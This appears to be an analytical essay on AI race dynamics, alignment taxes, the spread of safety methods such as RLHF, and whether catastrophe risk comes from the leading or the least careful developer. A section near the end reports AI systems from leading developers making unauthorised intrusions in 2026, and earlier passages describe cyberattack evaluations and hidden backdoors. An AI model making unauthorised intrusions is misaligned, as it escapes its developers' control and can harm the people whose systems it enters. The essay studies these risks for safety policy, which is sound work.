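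In practice, companies have responded more strongly than this. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger levels. It adds that some cited conditions that depend on competitors. Commercial pressure is a more likely explanation than the small loss of benefit in the formula.

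A careless developer can also stay out of a safety agreement and free ride on the care of those who join. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, prove that no system of taxes and rewards can always produce the best level of security, get everyone to join voluntarily and pay for itself. One of their two counterexamples uses the weakest-link rule. A system could still do all three in a particular case, but the result means that an agreement may need outside money or compulsion.

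### Whether a careless developer is capable of worldwide harm

Critics of the weakest-link view can reply that the least careful developer's AI may be too weak to cause a worldwide catastrophe. For example, a small company with no safety team and a mediocre chatbot may harm only its own customers.

Suppose the careless developer might not build a system capable of worldwide harm during the period, but has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Its risk is then 20% of the probability that it builds one. The four careful developers are certain to build such systems, and each still has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe.

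| Chance that the careless developer reaches dangerous capability | Its risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 13.5% |
| 100% | 20% | 23.2% |

If the chance that the careless developer has a dangerous system is 5%, it poses the same risk as each careful developer, because it is twenty times as reckless but one-twentieth as likely to have such a system. Above 5% it is the largest single risk, and it needs a chance of about 20% to outweigh the other four combined.

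Existing tests support the objection for now. In the joint evaluation by NIST and the UK institute, Kimi K3 reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so even a perfect score would be far from proof that a model could cause a worldwide catastrophe.

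A developer that is too weak to be dangerous today may not stay that way. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* puts the gap at less than a year. The weakest-link view depends on whether a developer can reach a dangerous level of capability, which it could do even if it always trails its rivals.

The view holds only if the careless developer's systems become powerful enough to cause worldwide harm despite whatever defences other companies and governments have by then. The developer could reach that point through its own research or by building on models that others have released. It must also still be careless when it gets there. If the leading developers met the same dangers earlier and published cheap ways to avoid them, a developer that is reckless now might be reasonably safe by the time its systems were powerful.

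A less drastic version of the argument applies to much less capable AI. Trout points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole AI industry without devastating the world. He compares this to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station. A serious AI accident could destroy public trust in every developer, including those that were not involved. This risk would give careful companies a commercial reason to police careless ones, even if they thought a worldwide catastrophe very unlikely.

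## Whether one developer's safety methods reach the others

A careless developer would be much less dangerous if it could adopt the leaders' safety methods at little cost. One laboratory's research would then protect everyone. If other developers can't use the methods, or don't want to, safety practices will stay uneven however good the research becomes.

A safety discovery protects people outside the laboratory that made it only if the laboratory publishes the method and other developers apply it. The method has to fit their models, and they need the skill and computing power to use it. They must also be willing to accept the alignment tax that usually comes with it.

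Even small obstacles can make it unlikely that every developer will apply a safety method. Suppose a laboratory publishes a method and, for each of five other developers, there is a 90% chance that the method fits its models, a 90% chance that the developer is able to apply it and a 90% chance that the developer accepts the cost. If these chances are independent, each developer has a 73% chance of applying the method, but the chance that all five do is only 21%.

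### Publication

Researchers publish much of their safety work, but a paper can leave out details that another developer needs. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the most advanced research as often hidden within large technology companies. By contrast, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) released the models and test questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, along with about 11 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, which other developers can reuse instead of paying to generate their own.

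A safety method is easier to share with a rival when its owner can explain it without revealing the technology it protects. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a Cold War example. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Both countries gained from avoiding an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. A safety method that is part of how a company trains its best model is harder to explain without revealing how the model is trained.

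### Fit, skill and computing power

The same alignment method can reduce one model's performance far more than another's. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applied one method to two models of similar size, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Increasing the strength of the alignment made both models more truthful, by about 7 percentage points for Llama and 5 for Qwen. But it also lowered their scores on a test of school mathematics, from 57.0% to 54.7% for Llama and from 82.2% to 65.5% for Qwen. A company building on Qwen might therefore reject a method that one building on Llama might accept.

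Other methods barely fit today's models. Engineers have worked on formal verification of software for decades, but Bucknall and colleagues judge the existing techniques inadequate for language models and for complex AI agents that interact with people.

A developer also needs people who can make a method work. Lambert writes that training a language model often takes tens to hundreds of people and millions of dollars. A small company may therefore fail to make a method work, even if it is willing to use it. It can buy some of the missing skill, since a large industry now offers model training as a service.

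The computing power a developer needs depends partly on when in training it can apply the method. Tice and colleagues trained small language models on ordinary web text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Each full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s, and a frontier model would need far more. They also tried adding the documents at the very end, in 1 billion extra tokens after the original 550 billion, which worked almost as well. In tests, the late version chose a misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version trained on them throughout. A developer with an existing model might therefore not have to retrain it from scratch.

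### Measured alignment taxes

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. If the score falls from 70 to 66, the tax is 4 points. If safety training raises the score, the tax is negative.

Tice and colleagues tested whether their method made models better aligned and whether it made them less capable. They gave models thousands of scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. Before any further training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios the documents did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. The table shows the finished models' scores on seven general tests, in per cent.

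| Test | No extra documents | Documents throughout | Documents only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53 | 51 | 47 |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 85 | 74 | 83 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35 | 30 | 36 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 66 | 55 | 63 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| Recalling facts (PopQA) | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Handling individual letters (CUTE) | 33 | 31 | 32 |
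| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 |

Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax, and they expect developers to adopt safety techniques more readily when the techniques are simple and do little harm to performance. An average loss of 2 to 4 points does look small for such a large change in behaviour. However, the version with documents throughout lost 11 points on two of the tests, and the late version lost 6 on general knowledge. Tice and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat the training runs, so they don't know how much of this was due to chance. They also tested small models on simple two-way choices, so the performance loss from making a frontier agent safe over several days of work could be quite different.

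Researchers disagree about whether the tax is avoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes. It cites an experiment in which a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, lost more general ability as it became safer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume a loss is unavoidable. This seems the better reading because measured losses vary so much between models and methods.

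*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several ways researchers have found to reduce the tax, such as using safety examples with shorter reasoning and not changing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. It also cites evidence that training a model to reason can severely damage its safety. A developer may therefore have to pay for safety training again after each upgrade.

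Test scores measure only part of what a developer gives up. They leave out staff time and sales lost to a delayed release.

### How training on human feedback spread

The best-known safety method to reach general use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it could work on complex tasks. They came from rival laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, and did the work partly because they worried that an AI system might pursue a badly specified goal.

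Their system learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is:

P = e^(r1) / (e^(r1) + e^(r2))

Here r1 and r2 are the clips' scores. If they are 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer clip 1 about 73% of the time. The system then trained on its own to earn high scores from the reward model. People had to judge less than 1% of what it did, which took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. Scoring everything by hand would have been far too expensive, so the reward model made the method practical.

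OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred the trained version's answers to the original's 85% of the time. They even preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion, so on this measure the alignment tax was strongly negative.

ChatGPT followed, and Lambert credits RLHF with making its success possible. By 2025, according to *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had all benefited from RLHF. Lambert considers RLHF and related methods crucial for any developer that wants the strongest performance, even though they require more computing, data and time than training on example answers.

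People in the field have argued about how much RLHF itself contributed. Paul Christiano defended his work on it in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought that training on example answers worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and that companies would increasingly have adopted RLHF even without safety researchers. One critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Another commenter credited the free and convenient chat window. The critic also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a much worse product made without RLHF, but was guessing about how Microsoft had trained it.

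Both sides of this argument expected companies to adopt RLHF because it improved products. They disagreed about how large the improvement was and how soon companies would have found the method on their own. The history of RLHF is therefore good evidence that a profitable safety method can spread through the industry, but not that a costly one would.

The spread of RLHF also did not protect everyone equally. RLHF trains a model to give the kinds of answers that the developer tells its raters to prefer. Lambert describes its use both for safety and for making answers warmer and better formatted. A company could collect thousands of judgements about tone and very few about dangerous requests. Bucknall and colleagues note that models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks despite RLHF. Recent tests also found that failure rates varied widely between companies' models.

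### Pledges to pause

A pledge to stop development if a model becomes too dangerous is much easier to copy than RLHF. Any company can read a rival's safety framework and write a similar promise without new hardware or specialist training. But keeping the promise could mean losing months of sales.

Such frameworks did spread at first. Bucknall and colleagues reported in 2025 that several leading developers had published one and that 13 more had agreed to do so by the AI Action Summit in France. But the Future of Life Institute found that by 2026 some large developers still had none, and that the four companies it graded highest had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, the promise that could cost them the most.

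The companies that pointed to their competitors seem to have held back because they were unwilling to accept the burden alone, not because they lacked knowledge or skill. However, the value of a pledge to a company depends more on what rivals do than the value of a training method does. Tracking the spread of a technical method with a high measured tax would be more informative, but companies seldom reveal enough about their training for outsiders to do this.

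### Safety work that makes systems more capable

RLHF spread because it made systems more useful, but usefulness can also make a company reluctant to share a method. Suppose a company finds a method that saves whoever uses it $50 million in accidents. The method also makes chatbots more reliable, which wins the company $80 million of business from a rival as long as no one else has it. The rival would want to adopt the method, but the company would lose that $80 million by sharing it.

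Suppose instead that the method slows chatbots down and costs any company that uses it $70 million in sales. The developer that found it loses nothing by publishing it, but the rival won't give up $70 million in sales to save $50 million. In both cases the rival goes without the protection, even if an accident would cost the public far more than it would cost the company.

Blomquist and colleagues call the link between progress in safety and progress in capabilities the "safety-capability paradox". Their example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which can improve oversight but also enable more powerful and riskier uses. They list alignment research, work on reliability and methods for supervising very capable systems among the areas where safety and capabilities are hardest to separate. A government that fears a rival's AI more than an accident has a reason to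 keep such work secret. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers present work on capabilities as work on safety.

They find it easier to separate out tools that detect harmful content, procedures for responding to incidents, shutdown mechanisms and controls on who can use a system. A developer could also publish these without helping a rival much. For more sensitive work, they suggest sharing through trusted intermediaries, or explaining the main principles while withholding technical details. Withholding details protects the owner but makes the method harder for a less skilled developer to apply.

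RLHF avoided this problem partly because Christiano and colleagues published it when it worked on video games and simulated robots, years before anyone could sell a chatbot that used it. A company that made a similar discovery today would be less likely to publish it if the commercial value were immediately obvious.

### Cooperation between rival countries

Bucknall and colleagues examine this reluctance between states, mainly the United States and China, and weigh four risks of working together on AI safety. Joint research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, or expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure. A partner could also use its access to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

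They then apply these risks to four areas of work.

| Area | What makes cooperation easier | What could go wrong | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a system, such as how much computing power its training used | It can often be limited to claims that both sides already know about | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a partner builds in a way to cheat | Less challenging |
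| Protocols: agreed procedures, such as standards for reporting incidents | They mostly write down shared knowledge | A country promotes standards that favour its own companies | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | Much of it reveals no secrets | A partner uses it to build dangerous systems or tampers with it | More challenging |
| Evaluations: tests of what a system can do | Tests for bias or false statements are not very sensitive | Tests of dangerous abilities reveal secrets or show a rival how to improve its system | More challenging |

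The last risk in the table is plausible. Researchers found that models did better on many problems when told to "think step by step". The instruction is useful in tests of a model's maximum ability, and some developers have since built it into their products.

Bucknall and colleagues based these judgements on reasoning and past cases, and did not measure the risks or compare them with the benefits. They do not advise against cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations. More importantly here, alignment training is not one of the four areas, and RLHF appears in the paper as an example of safety work that also improves performance. The paper's relatively hopeful conclusions therefore apply to agreeing on standards and checking claims, rather than to sharing safety methods with a rival.

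Verification could still help methods spread, because a developer may accept an alignment tax if it can check that its rivals are accepting it too. Published research also crosses borders without an agreement between governments. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

### What customers will pay for

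A developer might also pay for safety because its customers want it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies this with a mathematical model in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. This would directly damage only the agencies' reputations, but the provider still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge the agencies more for a safer model.

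In Tsoy's model each firm's cost per unit of output is:

c = a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how costly accidents are, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. N is the effective amount of safety training data, which combines the k examples the firm collects with the n the provider collects. The provider's examples are less relevant to any particular firm, so ρ is less than 1. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 10,000 examples from the provider are worth 100 of the firm's own. But unlike a firm's own examples, which help only that firm, the provider's examples help every firm.

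The provider invests more in safety when it has more customers, when accidents cost those customers more and when it has more bargaining power over fees. It may still invest too little because it doesn't receive the whole benefit. Suppose ten firms would each gain $3 million from a safer model, and the provider can capture half of this through a fixed subscription. If the safety work costs $20 million, the provider would earn only $15 million and would refuse, although the total gain would be $30 million. The firms would be better off covering the $5 million shortfall together, but each negotiates alone. If the provider could capture 80% of the gain, it would earn $24 million and do the work without outside pressure.

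In the model, when a provider makes its AI system safer, every firm that builds on that system benefits without having to learn the method. But a rival that trains its own systems gets no benefit.

Several of Tsoy's assumptions make the result less relevant to the most serious dangers. He considers only everyday failures, not catastrophes, which would mostly harm people who are not customers. He also assumes that extra safety investment never makes the AI less useful, which removes the alignment tax from the decision. His main analysis has a single provider, so it can't show whether competition between providers would make them neglect safety. The firms in that analysis are identical, and he does not test the model against data on what companies spend. The model therefore leaves unresolved Trout's worry that preventing a rare catastrophe brings a company no reliable advantage.

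### Evidence that would settle the question

Two kinds of information would show how far safety methods spread in practice. One is a record of which published methods each developer applies, to which models and since when. The other is a measurement, on each developer's own models, of how much each method lowers performance, adds to the computing power needed and causes delay, because these effects can differ so much between models.

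Suppose researchers chose ten cheap and ten expensive safety methods, all effective, and checked whether each of nine developers used them. Each group would have 90 possible uses. If developers used the cheap methods in 75 cases and the expensive ones in 70, cost would hardly matter, and one laboratory's research would come close to protecting everyone. If the figures were 75 and 15, the alignment tax would be the main obstacle, and research that made existing methods cheaper might do more good than discovering another expensive one. If developers used even the cheap methods in only 20 cases, the cause would probably be secrecy, poor fit or a lack of skill.

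Companies' own reports would not be enough to show that a safety method has spread, since a company could claim to use a method that it applies badly or not at all. Bucknall and colleagues discuss audits whose results outsiders could verify, but some of the techniques for such audits are still at an early stage.

The record would also have to show each developer separately. A total of 75 out of 90 could mean that all nine developers use most of the cheap methods, or that eight use nearly all of them and the ninth uses none. In the second case, the research would not have made the least careful developer any less dangerous.

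## Whether the danger comes from the leader or from those behind

How much a careless developer matters depends on whether a catastrophe is more likely to come from the most advanced AI system or from a less advanced one.

Suppose the leading developer has a 10% risk of causing a worldwide catastrophe, and a new method lets it cut that risk to 2%. If no other developer's system could cause a catastrophe, the world's risk falls by the same amount. If two other developers each have an independent 10% risk that stays unchanged, the product formula shows that the world's risk falls only from 27.1% to 20.6%. Safety research at the leading laboratory would be nearly enough in the first case, but would leave most of the danger in the second.

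Several mathematical models of a race to develop advanced AI assume an answer to whether the danger comes from the leader or from those behind, rather than testing it. They also show that developers behind the leader can add to the danger even if their own systems are harmless, because they give the leader a reason to hurry.

### Races in which the winner's safety counts

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that the first team to build a very powerful AI wins the race, and that only the winner's precautions matter. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

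For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.5 scores 1.0. It beats a team with capability 1.6 and safety 0.8, which scores 0.8, although the second team is more capable and its AI would have been safer.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival to be as bad as a disaster.

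If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins. Its safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.8 means a 20% risk of disaster and a lead of 0.3 means a 70% risk. The risk from the winner therefore depends on how close the runner-up is, even though the runner-up never builds anything dangerous.

The table gives the average risk of disaster from their formulas when μ = 2 and e = 1.

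| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, and so does more information. A team that knows a rival is almost level can see that a small cut in safety might decide the race, while a team that knows nothing expects the same cut to improve its chances only slightly. Less enmity makes the race safer. With five teams that know nothing, halving the enmity e reduces the risk from 60% to 20%.

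In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a promise by every team to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the teams consider such donations only 20% as bad as a disaster. This has the same effect as reducing e from 1 to about 0.56. A winner with a lead of 0.3 would then choose a safety level of 0.54 instead of 0.3, and the risk would fall from 70% to 46%. The teams would have to trust the winner to keep its promise just after it had become immensely powerful.

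Both versions end when the first team finishes, so a careless team that builds the same kind of AI a year later cannot cause any harm. This makes sense only if the first AI somehow prevents that harm.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also study firms that race to be first, but focus on how each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of winning but leaves less for safety. They find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry as a whole moves resources from safety to speed.

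In an invented example, an industry has $60 billion to divide between speed and safety. If two firms hold equal shares of the money, each might spend $10 billion on speed and $20 billion on safety, for a total of $40 billion on safety. If six firms hold equal shares, each might spend $6 billion on speed and $4 billion on safety, and the total spent on safety falls to $24 billion.

Firms keep racing when there are more than a certain number of them, even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

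### A safety level that rises by itself

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. A shared safety level, which represents the state of alignment research and society's readiness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Nobody pays for it, and both firms benefit.

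There is no risk while the leader's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, disaster occurs at a rate called the hazard, which may rise as the leader's capability moves further above the safety level. The other firm adds nothing to the hazard while it is behind.

Until a disaster, a firm with capability A1 and a rival with capability A2 earns:

e^(αA1 − βA2)

Here α is how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β, which is smaller, is how much it loses from its rival's.

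Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, a firm that is ahead may pause while the safety level and its rival catch up, and the two firms then advance together at speed g. Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the "effective hazard", a number that summarises how dangerous a race starting from the safety level would be.

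- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level with safety cannot sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In the middle range, both firms would earn more if both paced, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing just loses its lead.

Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the hazard is 0.3 whenever the leader is above the safety level.

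| Speed of safety progress (g) | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

When g is 0.9, a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up only a tenth of its speed, so it has little to gain from racing. This is a reason to fund safety research even if it makes no particular system safer today.

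However, faster safety progress does not always end the race. If the hazard grows in proportion to the leader's distance above the safety level, and grows slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety rises almost as fast as the firms can advance. The gap between the leader and the safety level then widens so slowly that racing carries little risk for a long time.

The model is of limited use for judging the danger from a careless developer, because it assumes that both firms automatically benefit from all safety progress. In the model, neither firm can refuse a safety method because of the alignment tax or fail to apply one for lack of skill.

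Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that develops a model internally can build a lead before rivals see it and respond. For a range of moderate hazards, pacing survives only if rivals see the model soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information about capabilities increases the danger, but their teams choose once and cannot react. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the information to punish a rival that stops pacing. Real AI companies make decisions repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide, at least when firms are willing to pace at all.

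### Races in which every laboratory adds danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that all the laboratories' work is dangerous. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower laboratory has more of this knowledge when it reaches a given level of capability.

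If three laboratories go at the same speed, each contributes a third of the total hazard. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three. A laboratory that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard for a laboratory to accept it. Under a common rule that binds everyone, the answer is the monthly discount rate r, here 0.25%. For a laboratory in a race it is:

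Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the laboratories stand to gain. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. The first term exceeds r because a laboratory bears only a third of the hazard that its speed creates. The second term comes from the chance to take the prize from a rival.

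A racing laboratory therefore accepts another month only if that month reduces the hazard about 33 times as much as the common rule requires. The table shows the consequences.

| | Racing | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power spent on capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of the takeoff period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Risk of catastrophe | 75% | about 6% |
| Risk if laboratories spend 25% of computing power on safety instead of 5% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

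If only one laboratory adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down somewhat, reducing the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what a common rule would achieve.

The risk a single racer imposes on the others depends heavily on whose work is dangerous. Suppose two laboratories kept to the common rule while the third carried on at 50%. If each contributed a third of the hazard, the total risk would be about 39%. If only the leading system were dangerous, the total risk would be 75%, because the racer would be the leader.

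Gan's most surprising result is that the laboratories would all slow to the pace of the common rule if they immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable. None could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each laboratory would also have to take account of the whole hazard rather than a third of it, because its research would advance all the others.

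Gan warns that real publication would fall short of this. A delay of a few months would give the publisher a head start, laboratories would keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read the results too. The model also assumes that all laboratories are equally careful for a given share of computing power. If one of them neglected safety, publication would give it the leader's capabilities without the leader's precautions. The result is therefore a poor reason to publish capability research while safety practice is as uneven as it is now.

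The figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend 50% on research and sets κ to match. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the benefit is 21 percentage points rather than 69. The common rule in the table is also an almost complete halt. If it could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the risk would still be 47%.

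### Learning from whoever deploys first

The developers behind might be safer than the leader because they can watch what happens to it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. An early release reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't.

Suppose each firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its system is unsafe. If the two systems are so similar that both are safe or neither is, a firm that waits for its rival's release will know for certain whether its own is safe. If the systems have nothing in common, the firm learns nothing by waiting and still faces a 20% risk.

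This gives firms a reason to wait, but whoever releases first gains a larger market share. Choi and colleagues compare what competing firms do with what would maximise their joint profits, and find three outcomes as the chance that a system is unsafe increases. At low risk, the firms release too early. At higher risk, too few release early, because each hopes to learn from the other. At very high risk, neither releases early, which is also what they would do if they cooperated.

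Choi and colleagues find that greater similarity between firms' systems makes a premature release more likely, so similarity does not always make firms more patient. If one of two similar systems is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits is more likely to face a successful rival with a larger share of the market. A premature release can also happen purely because each firm expects the other to go first.

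The developers behind can learn this way only if the first failure is survivable and they act on the warning. A firm can withdraw a faulty chatbot, but it can't withdraw a system that has escaped its control or undo irreversible harm. The model therefore fits early, limited accidents much better than the worldwide catastrophe in the weakest-link view.

### Where the models disagree

The five models differ in their assumptions about where the danger comes from, but in all of them rivals affect how fast or how carefully the leader works.

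| Model | Source of the danger | What rivals do |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's AI | A close runner-up makes the winner less careful |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | AGI with too little spending on safety | More firms move resources from safety to speed |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The leader's distance above a shared safety level | A rival that keeps racing makes it costly to pause |
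| Gan | Every laboratory's research | Each rival adds hazard and competes for the prize |
| Choi and colleagues | Any unsafe system that a firm releases | A rival's release can create pressure or provide information |

The two models also differ on whether better safety research slows the race. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier for Fudenberg and Koh's firms, but Gan's laboratories respond by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk in Gan's baseline would fall from 75% to 63% at the same speed. But the laboratories would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. A funder of safety research would therefore lose about a quarter of the benefit to the extra speed.

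Models also differ on whether firms slow down when the danger is greater. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms do not race when the hazard is high enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. This region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

The difference seems to come from what happens to the loser. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, whoever comes second is left with little, so slowing down offers no safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning profits while they pause, and the rival may pause too. Warnings about catastrophe might therefore restrain companies that expect to share the market, but not governments that expect a rival's victory to destroy them.

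### An experiment with players who fell behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 participants who played a race game in pairs online. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

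The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points. But a winner could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, if the maximum was 60%, a winner who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players behaved less safely when they were behind, and after their opponent had chosen unsafe development.

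The evidence is stronger for the effect of the opponent's choice than for the effect of falling behind. In the most detailed analysis, a player who was level and had just chosen safe development had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe development if the opponent had just done so. The effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses, and only barely (p = 0.048). In that analysis, after both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. After a player had chosen unsafe development and the opponent had not, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

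The experiment doesn't show that those behind are more dangerous overall. Winners made more unsafe choices than losers on average, because unsafe development was faster. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, and only if that player won or tied, so the experiment tests how rivalry affects caution but not whose carelessness would cause a global catastrophe.

A laboratory that has just lost its lead may still be worth watching closely. The experiment gives some reason to expect it to take more risks, and unlike most other developers that are behind, it already has very capable systems.

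### Intrusions by leading developers' systems

Events in 2026 showed that leading developers can lose control of what their systems do. AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all made unauthorised intrusions that year, though none was catastrophic. The Meta and Google intrusions happened in tests with the same outside firm.

These cases are evidence against assuming that a leading developer's systems are safe because the developer takes more care than others. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in the *AI Safety Index*, yet their systems did things nobody had authorised. The cases also suggest that greater capability is itself a source of danger, since a weaker system might have tried the same thing and failed.

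Reported incidents do not show that leading developers are more dangerous than the rest. Leading developers run more agents, give them harder tasks and may be more likely to notice and report what goes wrong. If a leader has four intrusions in 10 million hours of use and a smaller developer has one in 100,000 hours, the leader has four times as many incidents, but the smaller developer's rate is 25 times as high. A developer that doesn't monitor its systems might report no incidents.

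The Meta and Google cases may also not be independent evidence about those companies. If something in the outside firm's test made an intrusion easy, both cases might reflect the test more than either developer.

A fair comparison would count intrusions per hour of use, for systems with similar abilities and permissions, and record how serious each one was. Testers would also have to examine every developer equally closely. Even then, the comparison would measure only ordinary failures. A developer with many small accidents might be good at preventing large ones, or might not have had a large one yet.

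### How far behind the open models are

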